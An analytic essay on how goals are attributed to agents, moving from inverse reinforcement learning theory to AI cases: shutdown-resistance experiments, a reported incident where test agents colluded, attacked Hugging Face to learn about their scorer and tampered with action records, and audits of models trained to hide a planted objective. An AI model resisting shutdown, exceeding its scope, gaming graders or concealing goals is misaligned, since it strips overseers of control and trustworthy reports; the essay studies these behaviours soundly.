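For example, suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 when it leaves the left passage for home and 5 when it leaves the right passage for home, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Turning left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning right is worth 4.5. Now give the right passage a potential of 100 and everywhere else 0. The agent gains an extra 0.9 × 100 = 90 for entering the right passage and loses 100 for leaving it one step later, which is worth −90 after discounting. The additions cancel, so turning left is still best, even though the new reward function gives a large reward for entering the right passage and a large penalty for leaving it. On a longer route, each state's potential cancels in the same way, apart from the starting state's, which is the same for every policy.

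Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from potential-based additions and multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit even an infinite amount of data, and analyse how much this matters for different uses. Potential-based additions are harmless if one only wants the best policy, but not if one wants to know how pleasant the right passage is.

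### Whether simplicity separates preferences from irrationality

People don't behave optimally, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as having two unknown parts, a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner turns any reward function into a policy and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer who knows her whole policy $\pi$, including what she would do in situations that never arise, has to find a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$.

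Any reward function is compatible with a person's observed policy $\pi$, because the observer can pair it with a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward. Even perfect knowledge of her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. A helper who knows only her behaviour has no safe option, because whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the loss at least half as large as that from the worst possible mistake.

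Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't find the right pair by choosing the simplest one, meaning the one with the shortest program (lowest Kolmogorov complexity). Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three accounts of the left-turning agent, extended to every situation. For the maximiser, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. All three pairs are therefore close to the minimum length.

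The other part of their argument concerns the pair that correctly describes her. Reverse all her values, and have the planner reverse them back before it uses them:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

The reversed pair is about as simple as the correct one and predicts the same behaviour, but gives her exactly the opposite preferences.

Both parts assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number are short to write. This assumption seems safe because, although a language could encode the correct pair as a single 0, nobody could design it to do so without already knowing the answer.

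An explanation whose length is close to the minimum can still be much less probable than the shortest one. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a gap of 20 bits makes a difference of about a million to one. If a person's real values and planner were the shortest description of her behaviour, describing her as a maximiser with made-up rewards would take a few more lines, and simplicity could favour the truth by a large factor. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also requires any reasonable pair of planner and values to be much longer than the shortest pair. They conjecture this and support it with qualitative arguments.

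One argument is that a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgments of rationality vary, so a reasonable pair would contain information about whoever drew it up. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people who heard arguments about a famous puzzle of choice sometimes changed their minds about which answer was rational. These arguments make the conjecture plausible for everyday judgments of rationality. They are weaker evidence about the brain process that produces the behaviour, since that process might turn out to be the most compact description of the behaviour.

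The problem with the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing it again gives back the original, so either pair could be the one whose description needs an extra minus sign, and simplicity gives no reason to expect that to be the false one. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much, because a fixed rule with zero reward runs as fast as the policy. Penalising only complicated rewards also favours the fixed rule with zero reward, while penalising only complicated planners favours the maximiser with made-up rewards.

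### What assumptions about rationality would secure

If the observer may assume that people choose what they value most, the minimiser and the fixed rule are excluded, leaving the ambiguities that Ng and Russell faced. But anyone who regularly misses trains would then seem to like missing them. A common compromise is that people choose better options more often without always choosing the best:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

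Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well. The formula allows for occasional mistakes, but it counts a repeated mistake, such as always underestimating the time needed to reach the station, as a preference. Researchers can build in particular biases, or start from this formula and adjust the planner to fit the data.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable way to act. Observers cannot derive them from behaviour. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some of these assumptions. An observer can use them to justify a claim such as "she wants to catch the train", but the justification depends on the assumptions being right.

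Information about how someone reaches a decision could also help reveal their goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two missing tens. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice may call because she wants Bob's money and is relying on the odds to win. She may also call because she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and is relying on his confidence as a sign that he will. Calling is rational in both cases, even though her reward functions are exact opposites.

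If Alice were a program, an investigator could check whether she calls when an estimate from the cards is above 50%, or when an estimate from Bob's behaviour is below 50%. But this works only if the variables called "cards" and "Bob's behaviour" mean what their names suggest. The investigator therefore needs a decoding rule for Alice's internal states, and faces all the difficulties that such rules involve.

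### A goal and a set of beliefs for every system

An agent's choices depend on what it believes as well as what it wants. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) attribute goals and beliefs together. They describe a system's behaviour completely, by its possible inputs and outputs and the probability of each output after any history. An interpretation consists of an imaginary environment, which the system supposedly believes it is in, and a success signal, which it supposedly wants to occur at least once. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would make success more likely in that environment.

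Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, because if success is impossible in the imaginary environment, all behaviour is equally good, just as it is with a reward of zero. Other interpretations are more specific and make only one behaviour optimal. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has such an interpretation exactly when it is deterministic. For the agent that always turns left, the imaginary environment could be one where a single right turn makes success impossible forever. No environment makes tossing a coin at each junction the only optimal behaviour. The coin only picks at random among fixed sequences of turns, so if tossing it is optimal, some fixed sequence must be just as good.

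(Forgetfulness can change this. Suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether she has passed the first. Always turning and never turning both fail. If she turns with probability ½ at each exit, she succeeds with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, which is the best she can do.)

Even a deterministic system can have more than one interpretation. "The only even prime" uniquely specifies the number 2, but so does "the number of moons of Mars", and we can't work out from the number alone which description somebody had in mind. Similarly, the left-turning agent may believe there is food on the left and want to eat, or believe there is a cat on the right and want to get home alive. Each interpretation can make turning left the only optimal behaviour, so the behaviour doesn't determine the interpretation. McGregor and colleagues add that the alternatives can be "of very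 different character", unlike the simple rescalings that classical theorems of decision theory leave open.

McGregor and colleagues show that even contrived interpretations can easily meet the requirement that a system's beliefs change sensibly as it learns. If an interpretation fits now, an updated version will fit after the next observation. The update follows Bayes' rule but, unusually, the system always assumes it hasn't succeeded yet. This assumption makes sense because only the first success counts, so the system's actions matter only if it hasn't already succeeded.

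This result is stronger than Putnam's claim about stones in one respect, because it covers everything the system would do, not just one stretch of its history. But McGregor and colleagues don't claim that all permissible interpretations are equally good. They say their framework doesn't yet rank them, and that it will rarely be useful to explain an animal's behaviour by saying the animal believes it must do exactly what it does.

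### Four choices behind a claim of agency

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on a *reference frame*, which consists of four choices:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the system's boundary lies | A person feeling her way with a stick, counted with or without the stick |
| Which causal variables describe it | One choice of variables identifies an agent where another finds none |
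| What counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° |
| Which changes count as adaptation | A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs |

One could describe a broken thermostat as having the goal of setting the room to 20°, or a rock as having the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. Abel and colleagues think these goals are meaningless only relative to some principle that excludes them, and they call the choice of principle arbitrary. They describe their argument as philosophical and leave an exact definition of a frame and a formal proof for later work.

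In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that this makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They propose a measurable condition that any agent must meet, which is that its own past activity changes the rules by which it transforms its inputs.

But it isn't clear that Kagan and colleagues' condition avoids the choice of a frame. If a program learns by adjusting its weights, we can say either that its rule changes or that its rule is fixed and the weights are part of the state it acts on. They also put "classical on/off thermostats" in their lowest class and "Bang Bang thermostats" in the next one up, although a bang-bang controller only switches on and off. They may have had different models in mind, perhaps one with memory and one without, in which case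 the class depends on the model.

### Prediction as a test

Dennett chose between descriptions by asking which is useful for prediction. If we assume that a chess program wants to win, we can anticipate many of its moves without seeing its code. Saying that a rolling rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a formal test in this spirit, which they took from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and others. They calculate how probable a path $\tau$ would be for an agent with some goal $R$, and for a "device" that follows some rule $d$ without any goal:

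$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The numbers $\eta$ are the weights that the investigator gives to each goal and rule in advance. In a small grid world, each possible goal was to reach a particular accessible square. One simulated policy reliably went to the square where the goal used to be, and the test gave it a probability of over 99.9% of being an agent. The probability was about 7% for another policy, which had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

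The investigator still has to choose the list of goals. If "follow exactly this path" were on the list with a high weight, any path would look like an agent's. But an investigator who hasn't seen the path has no reason to favour it over any other sequence of twenty moves in four directions. There are 4<sup>20</sup>, or about a trillion, such sequences, so each would get a tiny weight if the weight were spread evenly. The test therefore gives little weight to goals that someone could only have written down after seeing the path.

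Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a related measure in 2024. It scores how far a system is directed towards a particular goal by how well its choices can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising for that goal. Suppose a mouse comes to a series of junctions, each with two branches, one of which leads towards some cheese. Guessing at random predicts the mouse's choice half the time. If the mouse always takes the branch towards the cheese, assuming that it wants cheese predicts every choice, which saves one bit of information per junction compared with guessing. If it takes that branch three times out of four, the saving is about 0.19 bits per junction, and if it wanders at random, there is no saving.

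### Mice, cheese and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no score of this kind measures an objective property. They start with cases where behaviour can't make any difference. If the maze contains no cheese, nothing the mouse does will get it cheese, so random wandering is as good as any other behaviour. If a stone takes the mouse's place, it can't move, so its behaviour can't make a difference either.

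MacDermott and colleagues can answer these cases with their proof that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score for such a goal, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. This objection seems weak, because zero is the right score when a goal predicts nothing about a system.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's next case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They say that the result then depends on how we model the situation. That's true, but it may just be because there are two possible goals. If the mouse's goal is only to reach the black hole, its choices make no difference and the score is zero. If its goal is to get there quickly, some routes are better than others, so its choices provide evidence about whether it has that goal.

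Their argument about granularity is more persuasive. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or be content to claim it and eat it later. An experimenter could test these possibilities by swapping the cheese or delaying the meal. But adding another condition makes each goal more specific, and no finite set of tests covers every condition.

Other agents complicate the measurement. If two mice are competing and one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the investigator must model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem, but a quantity can be hard to compute and still be objective. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

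They are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, but concede that the probe's limitations may explain the result. The experiment gives little support to the claim that there is no fact about which task a network has learned, since anyone could find out by running the network on examples of both.

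### Whether a frame makes the answer arbitrary

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness is about the relation between a system and the model used to describe it. Like the train passenger's motion, the measurement can be relative without being arbitrary. Once an investigator has specified the cheese, the junctions and the method of scoring, the mouse's behaviour determines the score.

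The four choices that Abel and colleagues describe also differ in how much freedom they give the interpreter. Counting the stick as part of the person or leaving it out is harmless, because each option gives a true description of a different system. The choice of what counts as a meaningful goal can be much more damaging. If an interpreter may attribute any goal, including "do whatever it did", the goal's content comes from a record of the behaviour, just as the list of primes came from whoever labelled the stone's temperatures. Requiring the goal to predict new behaviour better than a rule without a goal removes most of that freedom.

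Prediction doesn't remove all of the ambiguity. The maximiser and minimiser readings give identical predictions in every situation, so Dennett's test can't distinguish them. Dennett could reply that there is no further fact about which goal the system has. That is easier to accept about a thermostat than about a person, who would normally object to being treated as if she wanted the opposite of everything she chose.

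### Varying the environment

If an observer knows how a person's values determine her choices, however, he can learn a great deal about those values by watching her in new situations. Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), consider a person with fixed values who performs a series of tasks, in each of which she maximises the sum of her own reward and an extra reward that the observer knows. Her behaviour in a single task is always consistent with infinitely many reward functions, but an observer who can design the tasks can identify her values as accurately as he likes.

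The observer does this by giving her a choice between staying where she is and going to a reference place with a value of 0. If her reward for a place is $\theta$ and he adds $r$, she will stay only if $\theta + r \ge 0$. Suppose $\theta$ lies between −1 and 1. If she stays when $r = 0$, then $\theta$ is at least 0, and he can try $r = -0.5$ next. Each choice halves the range, so after ten tasks it is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, wide. Every task can include such a choice for every place, so the number of tasks doesn't grow with the number of places.

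One ambiguity remains, because adding the same number to every place's reward never changes a choice. Amin and colleagues regard this as harmless. However, their result depends on rewards belonging to places. If rewards can also belong to moves between places, potential-based additions cancel on every route, so rearranging the maze doesn't reveal them.

Changing the agent's patience can distinguish between reward functions that previously led to the same behaviour. In the earlier example, the modified reward function gave 90 for entering the right passage and −95 for leaving it, counting the original 5. If the discount factor $\gamma$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, turning right becomes worth 90 − 47.5 = 42.5, while turning left is worth 5. An agent with these rewards would now turn right, but one with the original rewards would still turn left. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*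 (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general result of this kind for agents that choose somewhat randomly, with probabilities that depend on the values of their options. Observing such an agent with the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to a constant.

Neither result answers Armstrong and Mindermann, because both assume a known rule for turning values into choices. Amin and colleagues' observer also needs to know that the extra reward counts in favour of staying. Someone could use the same method on a person by offering her £5 to turn right, but they would have to assume that she likes money and tends to choose what she likes.

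### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues used varied environments to investigate the goals of trained neural networks. In the video game *CoinRun*, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so an agent would get the same reward whether it was trying to get the coin, go right or reach the wall. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

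Counting coins alone could have wrongly suggested that the agent's goal was to get them. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a simple script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

To test whether the agent's goal was "go right" or "go to the wall", Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Their network also had a *critic*, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So "go right" fits the part that chooses the moves, while "go to the wall" fits the critic. The agent's goal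 therefore depends on where its boundary lies, as Abel and colleagues would predict. The part that chooses the moves is the relevant one for predicting how the character moves.

"Go right" could still mean several things. The agent always started on the left, so it may have been moving away from its starting point, or towards parts of the level it hadn't seen. A mirror-image level would help separate these explanations, though an agent that had never seen one might play badly. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals could explain the behaviour. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did, although nothing in its training had required it to favour either.

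Varying the environment during training changes the agent rather than revealing what an existing agent would do. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, misdirected behaviour became much less common. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level even though training varied their position only within the rightmost 20%.

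No arrangement of coins and walls could show that the *CoinRun* agent wants to be on the right, rather than that it wants to avoid the right and is very bad at doing so. The difference would matter if someone needed to give the agent what it wants, but nobody does. For predicting or retraining the agent, the two accounts are interchangeable.

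## Testing claims about the goals of current AI systems

Moving a coin was enough to show that a video-game agent hadn't learned to collect coins. Language models are harder to test because they work on open-ended tasks, and a small change in their instructions can change what they do. They also describe their actions in words people use for human motives, which gives investigators more evidence but may tempt them to take those descriptions at face value.

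### Models that did not comply with shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that its machine would shut down the next time it asked for a problem. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

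One explanation is that these models value their own survival. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggested a duller one in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The user had asked the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop it finishing them, without saying which mattered more. To test this, they reworded the instructions and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version:

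| What the model was told | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted Gemini as complying only when it asked for the next problem straight away, which it did in 7% of runs. The other 93% weren't necessarily sabotage, since an attempt to hand in the answers early also counted as non-compliance. The researchers also tried the two clearest versions on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and neither tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

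If the models had a strong survival drive, the threat of being wiped should have lowered compliance, but it didn't. A weak drive is harder to exclude, because a model that slightly preferred to survive but cared more about following clear instructions would give the same results. The last row of the table removes the unfinished task but doesn't threaten the model with deletion. A better test for a weak preference would threaten deletion with no task left and no statement about priorities. Even then, 1,000 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

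Palisade's later results are harder to explain by ambiguity alone. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism, and some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Clearer instructions generally reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed that, in their own set-up, Palisade's clearer wordings worked less well than theirs.

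This exposes a weakness in "the instructions were ambiguous" as an explanation. Its supporters can always decide whether a wording was clear after seeing whether it worked. To make the explanation testable, they would have to say beforehand which wordings count as clear. Palisade also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions. We wouldn't expect that result from either a survival drive or simple ambiguity.

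Gemini may also have worked around the shutdown because it treated the whole setup as a puzzle that seemed to require doing so. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning, and 89% of those with one, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post thought they had missed the point. Avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task, so a capable model that doesn't value survival for its own sake may still conclude that it should stay on. An instruction that overrides this reasoning in one case doesn't show that the reasoning is absent. One of the two researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow version of the reasoning, in which the model avoids shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its current task, from a general tendency that training has instilled. He thought the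 narrow version and ordinary instruction-following explained all the results.

Both attributed the behaviour to the unfinished task, as does the title of Palisade's later paper, but they disagreed about what to expect from more capable models. These experiments can't settle that disagreement. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. The evidence supports the first claim much better than the second. The paper adds that most of the results for twelve of Palisade's thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

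### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to attack anyone outside the test. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

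The first explanation was that the agents wanted the answers. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, and may not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026) gave a similar motive but did call the behaviour cheating. It said without qualification that the agents had "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online".

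Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research reached a different conclusion after six days at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that would mark the agents' work. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. For 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, AI assistants listed every motive they could find in that reasoning:

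| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both reasons, so the top two counts don't show whether METR's account or OpenAI's is correct. When the assistants had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. This split is also uncertain, because an agent might have looked for records of other attempts to find solutions or to see how the scorer had marked them.

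The agents' earlier progress is better evidence for METR's account. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had found a way to work out the expected answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and took it to mean that the scorer would also check *how* they had got the answer. (Here and below, "took", "believed" and "wanted" are shorthand for what the agents wrote and how they acted on it.) Information about the scorer might have helped them with that check, but more answers wouldn't have. OpenAI hadn't actually implemented the check, so the agents could apparently have received full marks by submitting what they had.

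An observer who saw only the actions of agents that had the right answers might have concluded that they didn't want to pass. Their behaviour makes sense as an attempt to pass only if we also attribute a false belief to them, which in this case appears in their written reasoning. McGregor and colleagues' point that goals and beliefs have to be attributed together therefore matters in practice here.

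The explanation that fitted the shutdown experiments doesn't fit this incident well. The instructions restricted agents to the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. METR found agents that recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway, and none that decided it was an intended part of the task. Those transcripts are hard to reconcile with Fortune's suggestion that the agents may not have seen their work as cheating. Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions, apparently to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

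Conflicting instructions may still have played some part, since agents received assignments from one another. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes that this training generalised to improvised channels. The training might also explain why some agents risked failing their own task by joining experiments to help the rest. These cases are hard to explain if every agent wanted only its own passing score. Some of these agents thought they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose by helping, but at least one gave up a large remaining budget.

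In April, Fortune (2026) described a University of California study of "peer preservation", which found that models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty, avoiding harm to other agents, or showing "something resembling AI solidarity". In the attack on Hugging Face, only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a reason for joining, so it seems to have been a secondary motive.

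A commenter on a post that one of the investigators wrote for the blog Planned Obsolescence proposed a simpler explanation. The system may have been trying very hard to complete the task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways of doing so. OpenAI's figures support this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. If the agents had wanted access to other computers for its own sake, the difficulty of their tasks should have mattered much less.

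OpenAI also reviewed the research model's training and found several cases in which the model had got around a restriction and been rewarded for the result, which made it more likely to do the same again. The model also probed its surroundings more often as one training run went on. Training thus selected for getting the result by whatever route worked, much as it selected for going right in *CoinRun*. But OpenAI's reviewers searched past training for such behaviour after they knew what had happened, so they were likely to find examples that fitted.

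METR qualifies its conclusions more than OpenAI does. It calls its answers preliminary and says it had no time to inspect the classification of motives in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the reading, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. OpenAI also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, but stated the motive as a finding. METR's account of the immediate aim seems better supported, and it is compatible with OpenAI's broader claim that the agents were trying to get a good score by illegitimate means.

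An experiment could test whether the agents wanted information about the scorer or the solutions themselves. Researchers could tell some agents exactly how the scorer worked, and give others the solutions without explaining the scorer. Agents that wanted information about the scorer should lose interest in Hugging Face in the first case, and agents that wanted solutions should lose interest in the second. But METR couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data.

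Even with such access, asking for *the* goal of the model might be misleading. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software that its ChatGPT customers get. The weights were the same. Any description of what the agents were after in July therefore has to include the situation OpenAI had put them in.

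### Models with a known objective

Nobody could check whether METR's answer was right. Samuel Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by deliberately giving a model an objective and asking teams who didn't know it to find it.

Researchers trained a language model to please *reward models*, the automated graders that developers use in training, including by exploiting the graders' faults. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such faults, for example that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these faults and to conceal this. The model also exploited faults that it had only read about. This is a good reason to describe it as having an objective, because separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, wouldn't have extended to faults it hadn't been trained to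 exploit.

Three of the four teams could examine the model's weights and activations and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. The first three teams found the objective, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also reports, and the fourth did not. The successful teams questioned the model, searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders. Because they had both the activations and the training data, which included documents describing the faults, the comparison between teams doesn't show how much reading the activations contributed by itself.

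Testing a single model can't show how well a method works in general, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat a blind test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and had an AI agent investigate them. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or being sceptical of AI regulation. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from sample conversations showing it. All the models then received either milder or more thorough training not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

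The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second AI model to write many different openings for the model under investigation to continue. Tools that read or changed activations were less useful overall but helped with some models. For example, on one model sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without tools, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language.

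Some tools produced false readings. One tool altered a model's activations in a direction that should have made it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. Correct evidence didn't always help either. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator read summaries that described this directly but interpreted it as flattery. In another case, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator didn't think of cheating. In both cases, the investigator had a good description of some states or outputs but no correct hypothesis about their purpose.

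### From planted goals to unplanned ones

How researchers planted a behaviour strongly affected whether the investigator found it. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had milder training against confessing it, but only 22.2% for models that had learned it from conversations and had more thorough training. The best tool reached 86.6% on the first group but hardly helped with the second.

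This is a reason to be cautious about goals that nobody planted. A model that has read thousands of documents describing its own behaviour can repeat parts of them if an investigator finds a way to elicit them, but the training data contains no such description of a goal that arises as a by-product of training. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training of this kind changes a small, recognisable part of a model's activations, while an unplanned goal might be spread more widely.

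Some unplanned goals could nevertheless be easier to find, since nobody would have trained the model to hide them. The investigator reliably found flattery and self-promotion by talking to the models, because these appeared in ordinary answers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing. Audits with planted goals are therefore better at showing that a method doesn't work than at estimating how often it would succeed elsewhere. If a method can't find a planted goal, we have little reason to trust it to find an unplanned one.

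Researchers know what they trained a model to do, but they still have to interpret what it learned because, as *CoinRun* showed, a system may learn something else that fits the same training. Testing the model on cases that weren't in its training, as Marks and colleagues did with the remaining faults, supports their description of the objective much better than the training procedure alone does. Many of the behaviours in *AuditBench* are closer to habits than to goals, so finding them is easier than finding out what a system is ultimately trying to achieve.

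### Chimpanzees and scheming

Researchers use *scheming* to mean an AI system's covert and strategic pursuit of goals that its developers don't want it to have. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on scheming repeats the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. They take the risk seriously and say that better evidence is needed because scheming is possible in principle.

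The most famous ape in sign language research was a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and her trainers thought she had combined two words to make a new one. But a chimpanzee who noticed some water and then a bird would have made the same two signs. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that his own chimpanzee, Nim, could use language, recorded all of Nim's sessions and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim, who often seemed to produce signs almost at random until he got food or a tickle. Support for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

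Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the work on scheming: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes results in language that the evidence doesn't justify. In the best-known anecdote they discuss, GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told the worker that it was blind. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and had operated the browser because GPT-4 couldn't.

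Summerfield and colleagues' point about controls matters most for claims about goals. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and it did. This shows that the model can underperform on purpose, but we would also expect this from a model that simply follows instructions. Summerfield and colleagues say the same of experiments in which a model has to choose between finishing its work and shutting down. They suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If it wavers between the desserts as it does about shutdown, the original result is alarming because of the shutdown story, not because of how the model behaved.

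They also compare a language model to an actor. An actor who plays a gangster may break a rival's legs on stage, but the performance is no evidence of what he wants or how he will behave at home. On this view, an experiment that puts a model in a fictional company and gives it an opportunity for blackmail shows only how the model plays a part.

One good reply to the actor comparison is that an AI agent with access to real computers can do the same harm whether it has sincere goals or is only acting like a character who has them. The comparison is a good objection to claims about what a model "really" wants, but a weaker objection to predictions about what it will do. Those predictions depend mainly on which situations lead it to act like that character.

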